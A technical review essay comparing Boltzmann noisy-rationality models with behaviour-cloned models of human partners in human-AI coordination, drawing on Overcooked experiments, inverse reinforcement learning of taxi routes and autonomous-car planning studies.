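# Boltzmann and data-driven models of human partners in human-AI coordination

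## Why an AI partner needs a model of the person

Research on human-AI coordination studies AI systems that share a task with a person, such as a robot that fetches plates while someone cooks or a car that merges in front of a human driver. The right action for the machine depends on what the person is about to do, so its designers must make some assumption about human behaviour, even if they don't state it. Researchers call this assumption a human model. One long-standing human model, the Boltzmann model, assumes that people mostly pick good options but occasionally pick worse ones at random. A data-driven model instead predicts behaviour from recordings of what people did. The two can make very different predictions about the same person, especially if that person keeps making the same mistake.

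*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) describes a shared task as a multi-agent Markov decision process. The process has a set of states, each a full description of the situation at one moment. At every step, both players choose an action, a transition rule determines the next state from the current state and the two actions, and a reward function assigns a number. The transition rule can include randomness. In a common-payoff game, both players receive the same number, so neither can gain at the other's expense.

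A player's policy gives the probability of each action in every situation. J(π, h) is the total reward a pair can expect when the AI follows policy π and the person follows policy h. The AI's best response to h is the policy π that makes J(π, h) as large as possible. Because the best response depends on h, choosing the best AI policy for a shared task requires some assumption about the person. Designers do not know the true h, so they work out the best response to a guess and then pair the AI with the real person. The loss from a bad guess is how much more reward the pair could expect if the AI used the best response to the true h.

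### What a wrong guess costs

Designers of AI for competitive games have long been able to rely on a very crude assumption, that the other player is perfect. Carroll and colleagues explain why with two small payoff trees. In the competitive tree, the AI moves left or right, the human then does the same, and the human wants the AI's payoff to be as small as possible. The AI assumes a perfect opponent, so it goes right and expects 3. If the human blunders, the AI gets 7. In the cooperative tree, both players want the payoff to be large. The AI goes left because a perfect partner would then choose the move that earns them both 8. If the human blunders, both get 1, the worst possible outcome.

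An AI that plans for perfect play in a two-player zero-sum game (a game where one side's gain is the other's loss) does at least as well as it expected when its opponent plays imperfectly, though it may miss chances to exploit the opponent's mistakes. In a common-payoff game, a partner who plays imperfectly can only leave the pair with the payoff the AI expected or less.

Self-play, which trains an agent with copies of itself as the other players, owes much of its success to a guarantee that holds in two-player zero-sum games. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that sound self-play algorithms converge to a minimax equilibrium in these games, and that in a balanced game a player at that equilibrium does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Chess, Go and poker programs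 rely on this result. The guarantee disappears once a game involves cooperation, even with unlimited computing power, because there may be countless workable conventions and people use only a few of them. They point out that two agents who learn from scratch to talk to each other will almost certainly not end up speaking English. They also cite DORA, an earlier agent trained without human data, which reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of the board game Diplomacy but played poorly with anyone but itself in the full seven-player game, where players need one another's support.

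Whether the AI should trust its partner depends on how often the partner errs. Suppose the AI's right-hand branch in the cooperative tree is safe and yields 3 whatever the person does. Let p be the probability that the person errs after the AI has gone left. Going left then yields 8(1 − p) + 1p, or 8 − 7p, on average. This is more than 3 as long as p is below 5/7, about 71%. Above that, the AI should go right.

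That is a high error rate to tolerate, and it depends on the value of the safe branch. For a safe branch worth s, the threshold is (8 − s)/7, so a safe branch worth 7 lowers it to one error in seven. The threshold also means that a bad forecast can still lead to the right choice. An AI that assumes the person is perfect still chooses correctly when the person errs 60% of the time. If the person errs 80% of the time, the same assumption leads to the wrong choice, and the pair averages 2.4 instead of the 3 it would get from the safe branch.

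It also matters whether p is one person's error rate or an average over many people. Suppose one person in five always goes the wrong way and the other four never do. The average error rate is 20%, far below 5/7, so an AI that knows only the average goes left with everybody and earns 1 in every round with the fifth person. An AI that could recognise this person after a round or two would switch to the safe branch and earn 3. An AI whose model treats each error as independent of earlier ones could not do this.

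### The Overcooked kitchen

Much of the evidence comes from a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, which Carroll and colleagues built because they found no existing test environment designed to make coordination hard. Two cooks move around a small grid kitchen. They take onions from a dispenser, put three in a pot, let the soup cook for 20 time steps, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each soup served earns both players 20 points, and they try to serve as many as possible before time runs out. Each player has six actions: up, down, left, right, stay put, and "interact", whose effect depends on the tile in front of the cook, such as picking up an onion from a dispenser or putting it down on a counter. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) describes a version in which the pot starts cooking automatically at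 the third onion, and two cooks who try to step onto the same square both stay where they are.

The problem in the cooperative tree also occurs in this simple game. Carroll and colleagues describe a moment when one soup is ready and another pot still needs an onion. Because of the kitchen's layout, the human is better placed to add onions and the AI to deliver soups, and the best plan splits the work that way. But the human seems to be heading for a plate to deliver the soup. An AI that assumes a perfect partner expects the human to turn round and fetch the onion, so it keeps walking towards its own plates. Both end up trying to deliver the same soup while the other pot goes unfilled.

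The original five Overcooked kitchens are still the standard test. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count more than 700 papers that use Overcooked to study zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with a partner not seen in training, and they test their own method on the same five kitchens. However, scores are hard to compare across papers. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) warns that several implementations exist and that they differ vastly in difficulty. Game length also varies, with 400 steps in the 2019 experiments and 200 in Zhang and colleagues' study with people.

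### Self-play and its private habits

In a shared task, self-play amounts to searching for the policy π that maximizes J(π, π), an objective that does not include the person. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, call the resulting agents "brittle and stubborn" collaborators because they have only trained with themselves. In the ring-shaped kitchen, Carroll and colleagues noticed that self-play agents usually relied on everyone moving in one direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, for a given part of the task. People had no such preference, so the agents kept walking into them until the human gave way.

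Cross-play is an easy way to expose such habits. Researchers train several agents separately by the same method, then pair them with one another. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) did this in *OvercookedV2* with ten self-play agents per kitchen. The table shows the agents' average scores in each kitchen and what that kitchen tests.

| Layout | What it tests | Score with itself | Score with the others |
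|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Not colliding in a tight shared space | 259 | 257 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Dividing the work by who is better placed for it | 278 | 278 |
| Coordination Ring | Agreeing on a direction around a single loop | 214 | 96 |
| Forced Coordination | A joint plan, as neither cook can serve a soup alone | 199 | 138 |
| Counter Circuit | Finding a trick: pass onions over the counter and save the walk | 163 | 59 |

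In the first two kitchens, the agents are interchangeable. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, they lose more than half their score when paired with an agent they didn't train with, even though that agent learned by the same method.

Gessler and colleagues doubt that clashing conventions are the main reason. They trained more agents, again purely by self-play, but started the practice games from situations that had come up when different agents played together. The gap between the two scores shrank from 61 points to 8 in Forced Coordination, from 104 to 44 in Counter Circuit and from 118 to 71 in Coordination Ring. They conclude that the failures come largely from distribution shift, the difference between the situations a model trained on and those it meets in use, and that the original game is therefore a poor benchmark for coordination. The results support their explanation in Forced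 Coordination, but less so in Coordination Ring, where three fifths of the gap remained even though the score with strangers doubled. When an agent fails with a person in Overcooked, it may have misjudged the person, or it may only have met an unfamiliar situation, such as a plate on a counter where it had never seen one.

Good cross-play between agents is also weak evidence that they will play well with people. The table shows no gap for Asymmetric Advantages, but in the 2019 experiments, self-play agents in that kitchen used only the top pot and waited for its soup while their human partner filled the bottom one.

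### Stand-ins for people, and a score for predictions

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers usually begin with a human proxy. They make one by behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning on recorded human actions to train a policy that predicts what a person would do in a given situation. Carroll and colleagues divided their recordings of human pairs into two halves and trained a clone on each. One clone served as the human model that a designer might have, and the other stood in for the real human in the tests. Without the split, an agent trained with a clone would be tested with the same clone.

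The proxy is convenient but has known faults. When clones from the 2019 study played in pairs, most did about as well as average humans in the first three kitchens of the table and much worse in the last two. Clones also don't learn during a game, whereas people soon work out an agent's quirks and work around them. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions* suggests that the recorded games may have run too fast for the players to react. An agent trained with one clone can also do well with a similar clone for reasons that have little to do with people, so *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) does not use the proxy to judge methods that train with clones, and treats games with real players as the gold standard.

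Researchers can also test a human model more directly by measuring how well it predicts what people do. The usual score is cross-entropy, the average of −ln q over the actions people took, where q is the probability the model assigned to each action. Lower is better. Guessing uniformly among six actions scores ln 6, or about 1.79 per step, while a model that always assigns a probability of one half to the action taken scores 0.69.

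This scale penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A model that gives the correct action a probability of 90% nine times out of ten and 0.1% the tenth time has an average penalty of about 0.79, which is worse than that of the model that never went above one half. Carroll and colleagues saw this problem when they used self-play agents to predict people. The agents so often gave nearly all the probability to a wrong action that the experimenters had to set a minimum probability of 0.001 to keep the calculation from overflowing.

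### Two jobs and four positions

A human model can be good at predicting a person's next action but bad as a training partner for the AI, or the reverse. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, measure the two separately. To test prediction, they score each model's forecast of the next action at every step in recordings of two people playing together. To test each model as a training partner, they train an AI with it and then pair that AI with a human proxy.

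Predicting the human's actions helps an agent during the game. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives the example of an agent that foresees the human delivering a finished soup and is therefore free to get onions for the next pot. A model that serves as a practice partner is harder to build, because recordings contain only the situations that people get into with each other, while an AI in training experiments and leads its partner into situations that no human pair ever produced. If the model behaves oddly there, the AI will learn to exploit that behavior. However, some prediction errors never change the best response, as the 5/7 example showed.

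Researchers take four approaches to modelling the person. The first, noisy rationality, specifies the person's goal and assumes that they choose better options more often than worse ones, with errors that are independent from one moment to the next. The second copies recorded human behaviour and trains the AI as a best response to the copy. The third, used by Strouse and colleagues, skips the human model and trains the AI with a large, varied population of artificial partners, so that it does not depend on any single prediction. The fourth combines an assumed goal with observed behaviour. Laidlaw and Dragan's method starts from the goal and revises its forecast as it observes the person, while the method of Bakhtin and colleagues plans for reward but stays close to a cloned human policy.

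## The case for assuming noisy rationality

Supporters of noisy rationality start from the fact that people act to get what they want. A driver joining a roundabout wants to get through quickly without a crash, which rules out most of what the car could physically do. In *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019) find such models appealing because the models treat drivers as agents with a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) instead of as random agents. In *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, Sadigh (2017) objects to controllers that treat people as disturbances, like moving obstacles, and calls people "intelligent agents with approximately rational strategies".

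The argument is that people make errors less often when the consequences are worse, and that a formula with one adjustable number describes this pattern well enough to plan with.

### The formula and its one number

Let Q(s, a) be the total reward a person can expect after taking action a in situation s. The Boltzmann model for single actions, also known as a softmax, is

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)),

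where the sum runs over all the available actions a′ and β is the rationality coefficient. With two options worth 10 and 8, the better one has probability 1/(1 + exp(−2β)). The table compares this with a closer choice.

| β | Chance of the better option, values 10 and 8 | Chance of the better option, values 10 and 9.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.73 |

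At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person approaches perfect play. In between, the person errs mostly when the options are close in value, which is much of the model's appeal. Under this formula, a cook is far more likely to take a slightly longer path to the onions than to throw away a finished soup.

Only differences in value matter, so options worth 1,010 and 1,008 give the same probabilities as options worth 10 and 8. But if a designer switches from counting rewards in dollars to counting them in cents, β must shrink a hundredfold to leave the forecast unchanged. A β fitted in one task therefore can't be reused unchanged in a task with a different reward scale.

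The formula goes back to the choice theory that psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. Luce assumed that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options does not depend on which other options are available. It follows that each option has a positive weight and that people choose each option with probability proportional to its weight. The Boltzmann model sets the weight to exp(βQ).

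An awkward consequence of Luce's assumption is that the forecast depends partly on how the designer divides behaviour into options. Suppose β is 1 and a third option, also worth 8, is added to the two in the example. The probability of the best option falls from 0.88 to 0.79, even if the new option is nearly identical to the existing worse one, such as walking round the same counter one tile further out.

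### From single actions to whole routes

For tasks that require a long chain of actions, the model can also apply to a whole trajectory τ, the full sequence of situations and actions. The probability of τ is then proportional to exp(β × total reward of τ).

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived this formula without any theory of human psychology. They wanted to learn drivers' route preferences from GPS recordings and described each route by features such as miles of interstate and number of left turns. Many distributions over routes would reproduce the average features of the recorded trips, so they chose the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preference beyond those averages. In a road network where each turn always leads to the same place, that distribution is the exponential formula, with β absorbed into the feature weights.

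A softmax over whole routes can give different probabilities from a softmax at each junction. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good routes from A to B. One leaves A on its own road, while the other two share a road at first and then split. If the driver applies a softmax at A to the best value available down each road, each road gets 50%, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. A softmax over whole routes gives each of them a third. The junction-by-junction version also gives the routes different probabilities on the return trip, because they branch in a different order.

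Listing every route quickly becomes impossible, so the computation works backwards from the goal. Ordinary value iteration, the standard method for finding a perfect plan, repeatedly sets the value V(s) of a situation to the value of its best action. Soft value iteration replaces that maximum with a smoothed version:

V(s) = (1/β) ln Σ exp(β Q(s, a)).

Here Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the value of the next situation. Once the values converge, the policy is π(a | s) = exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))).

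In the three-route example, with β = 1 and every route worth 0, the point where the two routes split has a soft value of ln 2, or about 0.69, because there are two ways to continue. At A, the shared road has weight exp(ln 2) = 2 and the separate road has weight 1. The driver therefore takes the shared road two times in three, and each of the three routes has probability 1/3. As β grows, the smoothed maximum approaches the ordinary maximum.

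When outcomes depend on chance, the 2008 algorithm averages their exponentiated rewards. Ziebart and colleagues say that this relies on randomness having only a limited effect on behaviour. Where the effect is large, the algorithm gives lucky outcomes too much weight. At β = 1, it scores a coin flip between 10 and 0 at about 9.3, higher than a guaranteed 8, although the flip's average is only 5. The form of soft value iteration now commonly used avoids this by averaging the values of the possible next situations without exponentiating them.

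Ziebart and colleagues tested the whole-route model on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They fitted it to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 77.3% for the junction-by-junction softmax and 72.4% for a rule that always picked the fastest route. The whole-route model's gain over the softmax was small by this measure, but on a typical trip it gave the driver's actual route nearly three times as much probability. That difference matters for a planner that has to weigh several possible futures.

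### Little data, new places and unknown goals

The Pittsburgh road map had about 900,000 moves from one road segment to the next. Ziebart and colleagues described them all with 22 features, so the model had to learn little more than 22 weights. A method that learns the probability of each turn directly needs a new set of probabilities for every destination and every change in conditions, such as a road closure. With a reward model, the designer removes the closed road from the map and runs the backward computation again. The designer can also use the same weights in a different city.

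Sometimes the designer needs no human data. In Overcooked, the rules define the reward, so the designer can compute a Boltzmann policy for a new kitchen before anyone has played in it. Laidlaw and Dragan accept this advantage, although they go on to criticise the model. They add that reward models tend to transfer more easily to new environments than copied behaviour does.

Assuming noisy rationality reduces the data needed when the reward function is kept simple. Laidlaw and Dragan note that fitting a very flexible reward function to recorded behaviour becomes equivalent to imitation learning, and the advantage disappears. A designer who keeps adding reward terms to explain people's odd choices is moving towards the data-driven approach and will need correspondingly more data.

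The model can also run in reverse. Given a person's actions, it yields the probability of each goal they might have. Suppose someone has driven from A to B and g is a possible destination. With V_g as the soft value for a driver heading to g, Bayes' rule gives

P(g | path) ∝ P(g) × exp(β(V_g(B) − V_g(A))).

The reward collected between A and B is the same for every destination, so it cancels, leaving only the progress the driver has made towards g.

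For example, a driver starts ten minutes from both a café and a station, which are equally likely destinations. A few turns later, the café is six minutes away and the station twelve. If value is minus the travel time and there is one sensible route to each place, the probability that the driver is going to the café is 99.8% at β = 1. At β = 0.1 it is only 65%, because a driver that erratic could easily have strayed from the route to the station. If β is too high, one detour can be enough for the system to assign a high probability to the wrong destination.

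This lets a robot help someone without first being told what they want. Laidlaw and Dragan cite work by Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) and by Javdani and colleagues (2015) on assisting a person to reach an unknown goal. For example, a person might use a joystick to steer a robot arm towards one of several objects on a table. Each push on the joystick is more probable for some objects than for others, so the robot updates its estimate of which object the person wants and adds its own movement to theirs. It uses only what it observes during that one task. According to Sadigh, such systems act either on the most likely goal or on the whole set of probabilities, and revise their estimate at every step. Acting on the whole set lets the robot start helping early. If the two likeliest objects are side by side, it can move towards both before it can tell which one the person wants.

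### A car that plans on the driver's response

In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues used approximate rationality to predict how a driver would respond to an autonomous car. Autonomous cars traditionally predicted where other vehicles would go and stayed out of their way. In dense traffic, a car that does this may wait a long time to merge because its predictions don't account for other drivers braking when it pulls in.

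Sadigh's thesis sets out the method. One could treat the two drivers as players in a game, each reasoning about the other, but this is very hard to compute and people don't solve games in everyday traffic. Sadigh and colleagues assumed instead that over a short horizon the human driver can anticipate the car's plan and chooses the best response to it. If u_R is the car's plan, u_H the driver's, and R_H the driver's reward, the predicted response is

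u_H*(u_R) = the u_H that maximizes R_H(u_R, u_H).

The car then searches for the plan u_R that gives it the most reward once the driver has responded. To improve a candidate plan, the algorithm calculates how a small change in steering or speed would alter the driver's best response. The car carries out only the first step and then plans again.

The driver's reward combined five features: speed, heading, and distance from the edge of the road, the middle of the lane and the other car. Sadigh and colleagues learned the weights from one person's recorded driving, using the same exponential formula over trajectories as Ziebart and colleagues. They assumed noisy rationality only at this stage, to allow for imperfect demonstrations. During planning, the car expects the driver to make the single best response.

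Ten people then drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In one scenario, the autonomous car's reward included a term for slowing the human down, and the car merged in front of them. In another, it straddled two lanes to push the person to one side. At an intersection, it backed up slightly to get them to go first. The optimization produced all three manoeuvres, and nobody had programmed them as signals. People slowed down, moved to the intended side and crossed first significantly more than when the car was not optimizing for these effects.

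These results support the assumption that drivers respond roughly as their goals would suggest, but they are weaker evidence that the forecasts are accurate. People's reactions went in the intended direction but did not match those of the simulated ideal driver, and a driver with almost any sensible goal would brake for a car that pulls in front. The comparison was also between two rewards for the car, not two models of the driver. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) does compare driver models, and reports that a car plans more efficiently when it counts on the driver's response than when it treats the driver as a moving obstacle.

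The thesis acknowledges that the simulator was simple, that there was only one human driver at a time, and that real drivers differ from one another. It also recommends planning with a range of possible responses instead of the most probable one, so that the plan would again account for noise in the driver's behavior.

Another drawback is the amount of computation required, because the car has to solve the driver's planning problem every time it evaluates a plan of its own. In *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning*, Sripathy, Bobu and colleagues (2021) reduced this computation by letting the car use a simple forecast, such as constant speed and heading, until a better one seemed worth the extra computation. In their driving simulations, the car did about as well as if it had always used the best model, with far less computation.

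### Why past behaviour does not change the forecast

The main objection to Boltzmann models concerns how they treat a person's history. Laidlaw and Dragan derive the problem in a few lines. Soft value iteration yields a single policy π, and the probability of a whole trajectory is a product:

P(τ) = p(s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × …

To predict the action at time t from everything that came before, divide the probability of the history including that action by the probability of the history without it. Every earlier factor appears in both and cancels, which leaves

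P(a_t | s₁, a₁, …, s_t) = π(a_t | s_t).

Once the designer has fixed the reward and β, the forecast depends only on the current situation, not on what the person did earlier.

Laidlaw and Dragan illustrate this with someone who walks to work. Route B is the shortest, but the person has taken route A four days in a row. With β = 1 and values of 10 for B and 8 for A, the Boltzmann model assigns that run of choices a probability of about 1 in 5,000. On the fifth morning it still assigns B a probability of 0.88, although most people would expect the walker to take A.

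Adding the past to the state does not help. Even if the designer includes yesterday's route, the reward for walking to work today is the same whichever way the person went yesterday, so the values don't change and the probabilities computed from them don't either.

Estimating β from the walker's choices helps only a little. Four poor choices in a row are evidence for a low β, and some driving systems re-estimate β as they watch a driver. But the lowest sensible value is zero, which gives each route a probability of 0.50. With any non-negative β, the formula never makes a worse option more likely than a better one, so new estimates can lower the predicted probability of B but can't make A the more likely route.

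This limit can lead to a wrong decision. In the cooperative game described earlier, the AI did better by relying on its partner than by taking the safe branch, unless the partner erred more than 71% of the time. A Boltzmann model with known payoffs never predicts an error rate above 50%, so an AI using this model will always rely on its partner, even if the partner has picked the wrong branch in every round so far.

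Past behaviour becomes informative when the reward is uncertain, which makes goal inference possible. A system that allows for unknown preferences could conclude that the walker likes something about route A, perhaps a bakery, and then predict A correctly. But if the walker has never noticed that B is shorter, the prediction is correct even though the inferred preference is wrong. A helpful AI would then try to preserve the detour when it should point out the shortcut.

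Any fixed policy that looks only at the current situation, including one cloned from recordings, also ignores history. But a cloned policy can reproduce a mistake that most of the recorded people made, whereas a Boltzmann model with the correct reward gives even a universal mistake a lower probability than the right action. How much this difference matters depends on whether people's errors are consistent. To account for history, Laidlaw and Dragan propose a distribution over whole policies, so that a person's earlier actions count as evidence about which policy they follow.

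### Letting β vary

A single β implies that a person is equally competent everywhere, but someone may handle an open kitchen well and get confused in a narrow one. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the constant with a function β(s) of the situation s. The probability of a trajectory is then proportional to exp(−Σ β(s) c(s)), where c(s) is the cost of being in situation s and the sum runs over the situations in the trajectory.

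Because β(s) and c(s) appear only as a product, no amount of data from one person can separate what they want from how well they pursue it. A cost of 2 with β = 3, for example, has the same effect as a cost of 3 with β = 2. Lerner addresses this by studying several people who share a goal. If they all have the same costs but different β(s), differences in their behaviour reveal differences in skill.

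The formula also makes places with a low β(s) more attractive, although a low β(s) was meant to describe clumsy behaviour there. Suppose one route has a cost of 8 and passes through places where the person's β is 1, while another has a cost of 10 and passes through places where it is 0.5. The weighted costs are 8 and 5, so the model gives the higher-cost route a probability of 95%. The model can therefore represent a consistent preference for a worse route, which a constant β cannot do, but it does so by changing the person's effective goal.

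There is no evidence yet that the extension helps. Lerner planned to test it on Overcooked recordings of 88 people but did not get the experiments to run. The only result is preliminary and comes from a small grid world, where the method recovered the parameters of artificial agents built to follow the model.

Sun and colleagues change the values instead of β. Their model of a driver deciding whether to pass or yield keeps the two-option softmax but takes its values from cumulative prospect theory, in which people making risky choices overweight small probabilities and feel losses more than gains. The model can therefore predict a bias that drivers share.

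Neither change removes the independence property, because once the designer has fitted β(s) or the prospect-theory parameters, the probabilities depend only on the current situation. If one driver has needlessly yielded at five roundabouts and another has driven through all five without yielding, the model predicts the same behavior for both at the sixth.

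## The case for copying recorded human behaviour

A designer who copies recorded behaviour does not have to specify what people want or choose a β. But the designer needs recordings of people doing the task, and the copy is reliable only in situations similar to the recorded ones. Carroll and colleagues deliberately used a crude copy, reasoning that if even a naive human model made the AI a better partner, more sophisticated models would too.

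### From recordings to a clone

They recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for paid online tasks, and recorded pairs playing for about 1,200 time steps in each kitchen. They discarded games that ended early or scored below roughly what one person could earn alone, such as 220 points in Cramped Room. This left about 16 games per kitchen, ranging from 12 in Forced Coordination to 17 in Asymmetric Advantages. Dropping the low-scoring games also meant that the clones learned little about the weakest players, whose partners probably most need to predict what they will do.

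Each game provides two series of examples, one per cook, and each example pairs a situation with the action the cook took next. There are about 36,000 examples per kitchen. Carroll and colleagues split the games at random between the clone and the human proxy, and set aside 15% of each half to check the training, so each clone learned from about 15,000 examples.

With so little data, the description of the situation matters. The clone receives each situation as 64 hand-designed numbers. Most give positions relative to the cook, such as those of the other player, the nearest onion and dish, the dispensers, the serving area and the pots at each stage of filling. The rest give the cook's own position, the direction it is facing and whether there are empty counters alongside. Relative positions help the clone to generalise, because an onion two squares to the left calls for much the same move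 anywhere in the kitchen.

The clone is a small neural network with two layers of 64 units, which turns these numbers into a probability for each of the six actions. Training adjusts the network to lower its cross-entropy on the recorded actions, over roughly 100 passes through the data. The training objective doesn't include points or soups. If 70% of the recorded cooks fetched a plate too early in some situation, cross-entropy is lowest when the network gives that mistake a probability near 70%.

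The clones sometimes got stuck, for example by walking into each other indefinitely, so Carroll and colleagues added a rule that makes a clone take a random action after three steps in the same position. They also trained five networks on each half of the data and picked one from each half by hand. They chose a proxy that scored slightly higher than the clone because they expected a copy to play somewhat worse than the person it copied.

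### Training an agent with the clone

The clone could serve as the AI partner itself, but it would repeat the recorded players' mistakes. Carroll and colleagues instead placed it inside the game and trained a second agent to work with it. If c(a_H | s) is the clone's probability of taking action a_H in situation s, and T is the game's transition rule, the agent faces a new transition rule:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ c(a_H | s) × T(s′ | s, a, a_H),

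where the sum runs over the clone's six actions. The two-player game has become a one-player game in which the partner is part of the environment. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then search for the best response. They used proximal policy optimization, which makes actions more probable if they turned out better than expected and limits how much the policy can change in one update.

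In most kitchens, an agent that trained with a competent clone from the start settled into letting the clone do the cooking. The agent shared the reward, so it earned points before it had learned to do anything useful. Carroll and colleagues therefore started with self-play and gradually replaced it with the clone. In Cramped Room, the switch began after 500,000 steps and ended after 3 million. They skipped the self-play stage in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can earn anything alone.

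### Results with the human proxy

They compared this agent with two trained without human data, one through self-play and the other through population-based training. In the population-based method, three agents trained with one another while the algorithm periodically replaced the weakest with an altered copy of the strongest. Each agent then played with the human proxy.

The two agents trained without human data scored very well with partners trained the same way, but with the proxy they struggled to match even the plain clone. The clone-trained agent did better than both. An agent trained with the proxy itself did better still, and its lead over the clone-trained agent shows how much that agent lost because its clone matched the proxy imperfectly. The proxy-trained agent also scored far higher than self-play with the same partner, so the partner's weakness was not the whole reason for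 self-play's low scores.

In two of the kitchens, Carroll and colleagues repeated the comparison with planning algorithms. The first planner computed a nearly optimal plan for both cooks, took one step and replanned after the partner moved. It beat the reinforcement learning agents when paired with itself, but its score fell sharply with the proxy. Much of the loss seemed to occur because its plans relied on a partner that wasted no steps, and the proxy was much slower.

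A second planner, which could look up exactly what the proxy would do, scored much better. But when the planner used the clone's policy to predict the proxy's moves, the pair often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing.

To keep the search manageable, Carroll and colleagues made the clone and the proxy always take their most probable action. Suppose the planner waits because it predicts that its partner will step aside, but the partner's most probable action is also to wait. Nothing changes, so the planner repeats its wrong prediction and both keep waiting. If the partner stepped aside even one time in ten, the deadlock would last about ten steps on average. The loops are therefore a strong argument against planning with only a clone's most probable action, but a weaker one against cloning itself.

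### The study with 60 people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, again through Mechanical Turk. Each person played all five kitchens with one type of agent: self-play, population-based or clone-trained. Pairs with the clone-trained agent scored higher than pairs with either other agent in three kitchens, and about as well as the better of those pairs in the remaining kitchens. In some kitchens they also scored higher than two people playing together.

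The type of agent had a significant effect on reward (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01) in an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the spread within them. In follow-up comparisons, the clone-trained agent earned more reward than the agents trained by self-play (p = .01) and population-based training (p < .01).

The quality of the clone seems to explain much of the variation between kitchens. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the agent did less well in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit because the clones there were poor copies. In Asymmetric Advantages, the result depended on which side the agent played. On one side, its training went badly and it left most of the hard work to the human.

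The statistics are less secure than the main result suggests. Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 games, some because the recording was faulty and many because the person was obstructing the agent instead of cooking, which they thought was an attempt to test the agent's limits. With those games included, the overall effect shrinks to F(2,250) = 4.10 and the comparison with self-play just misses significance (p = .06). The paper again reports p < .01 for the overall effect, but F(2,250) = 4.10 corresponds to a p-value of about .018. The analysis also appears to count every game as a separate observation, since the first result has 224 error degrees of freedom, too many for 60 participants. Games by the same person tend to resemble each other, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-values imply.

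A reviewer of the paper by Carroll and colleagues noted that the error bars were clearly separate in only two kitchens. Another worried about learning effects, because everyone played the kitchens in the same order. The fixed order makes it hard to compare kitchens with each other, but it should not favour any of the three agents, since it was the same for all of them.

The study supports copying people's recorded behaviour over assuming that they play like the agent. It does not test copying against noisy rationality, although the reply to the reviewers did include a comparison with a noisily optimal partner.

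The agents' behaviour fits the scores. In Asymmetric Advantages, the clone-trained agent used whichever pot suited the situation instead of only the top one. In Coordination Ring, it sometimes led and sometimes followed. It kept to the shorter path when carrying a plate to a finished soup, even with a person in the way, but tended to go in the direction the person chose when carrying onions. Carroll and colleagues present these observations as speculative.

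### Does the copy have to be human?

The paper also raises an alternative explanation for its results. A clone behaves more randomly than a self-play partner, so an agent that trains with a clone encounters more situations. The agent might have improved for that reason alone, whether or not the clone resembled a person.

Carroll and colleagues thought it unlikely that robustness alone explained the benefit of training with a human model. Population-based training should also make an agent more robust, yet it did no better than self-play. A planner can cope with any situation, yet it also did badly with the human proxy when it assumed a perfect partner. The first argument is rather weak, because three agents that train together may not offer much variety. Carroll and colleagues suggested a better test: train one agent by self-play on arbitrary kitchens and see whether the wider experience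 recovers most of the lost performance.

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Their program randomly generates kitchens from about 10¹⁷ possible layouts, and one agent trained in them by playing with itself for 3 billion steps. Its training did not include the five standard kitchens. Eighty people then played with this agent and several others, half the people in Counter Circuit and half in Coordination Ring.

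The agent scored significantly higher than one trained in the test kitchen itself with a population of partners. It scored lower than the highest-scoring rival, a self-play method that adds randomness to the partner's moves and learns to predict them. But people rated the agent the most adaptable and least frustrating partner, and it collided with them least often, even though it had learned without any human data.

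Jha and colleagues did not include an agent trained with a clone, so their study can't show whether human data would have added anything. But Gessler and colleagues found that failures in Overcooked come largely from unfamiliar situations, and together the two studies suggest that some of the 2019 gain came from variety. One way to find out how much would be to train one agent with a clone and another with a partner that is equally random but doesn't resemble any human.

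### How reinforcement learning exploits a clone

Because training maximises J(π, c), the reward with the clone c, the agent can learn to exploit the clone's errors. Suppose the agent leaves plates on a counter where no recorded cook found one, so the clone's reaction to them is arbitrary. If the clone uses the plates, the agent learns to leave them there, but a real person may be puzzled.

A clone's own moves can also take it into unfamiliar situations. If it has a 1% chance at each step of making a move no person would make, about 98% of 400-step games will include at least one such move. Each one can lead to a situation for which the clone has no data, where further odd moves are more likely.

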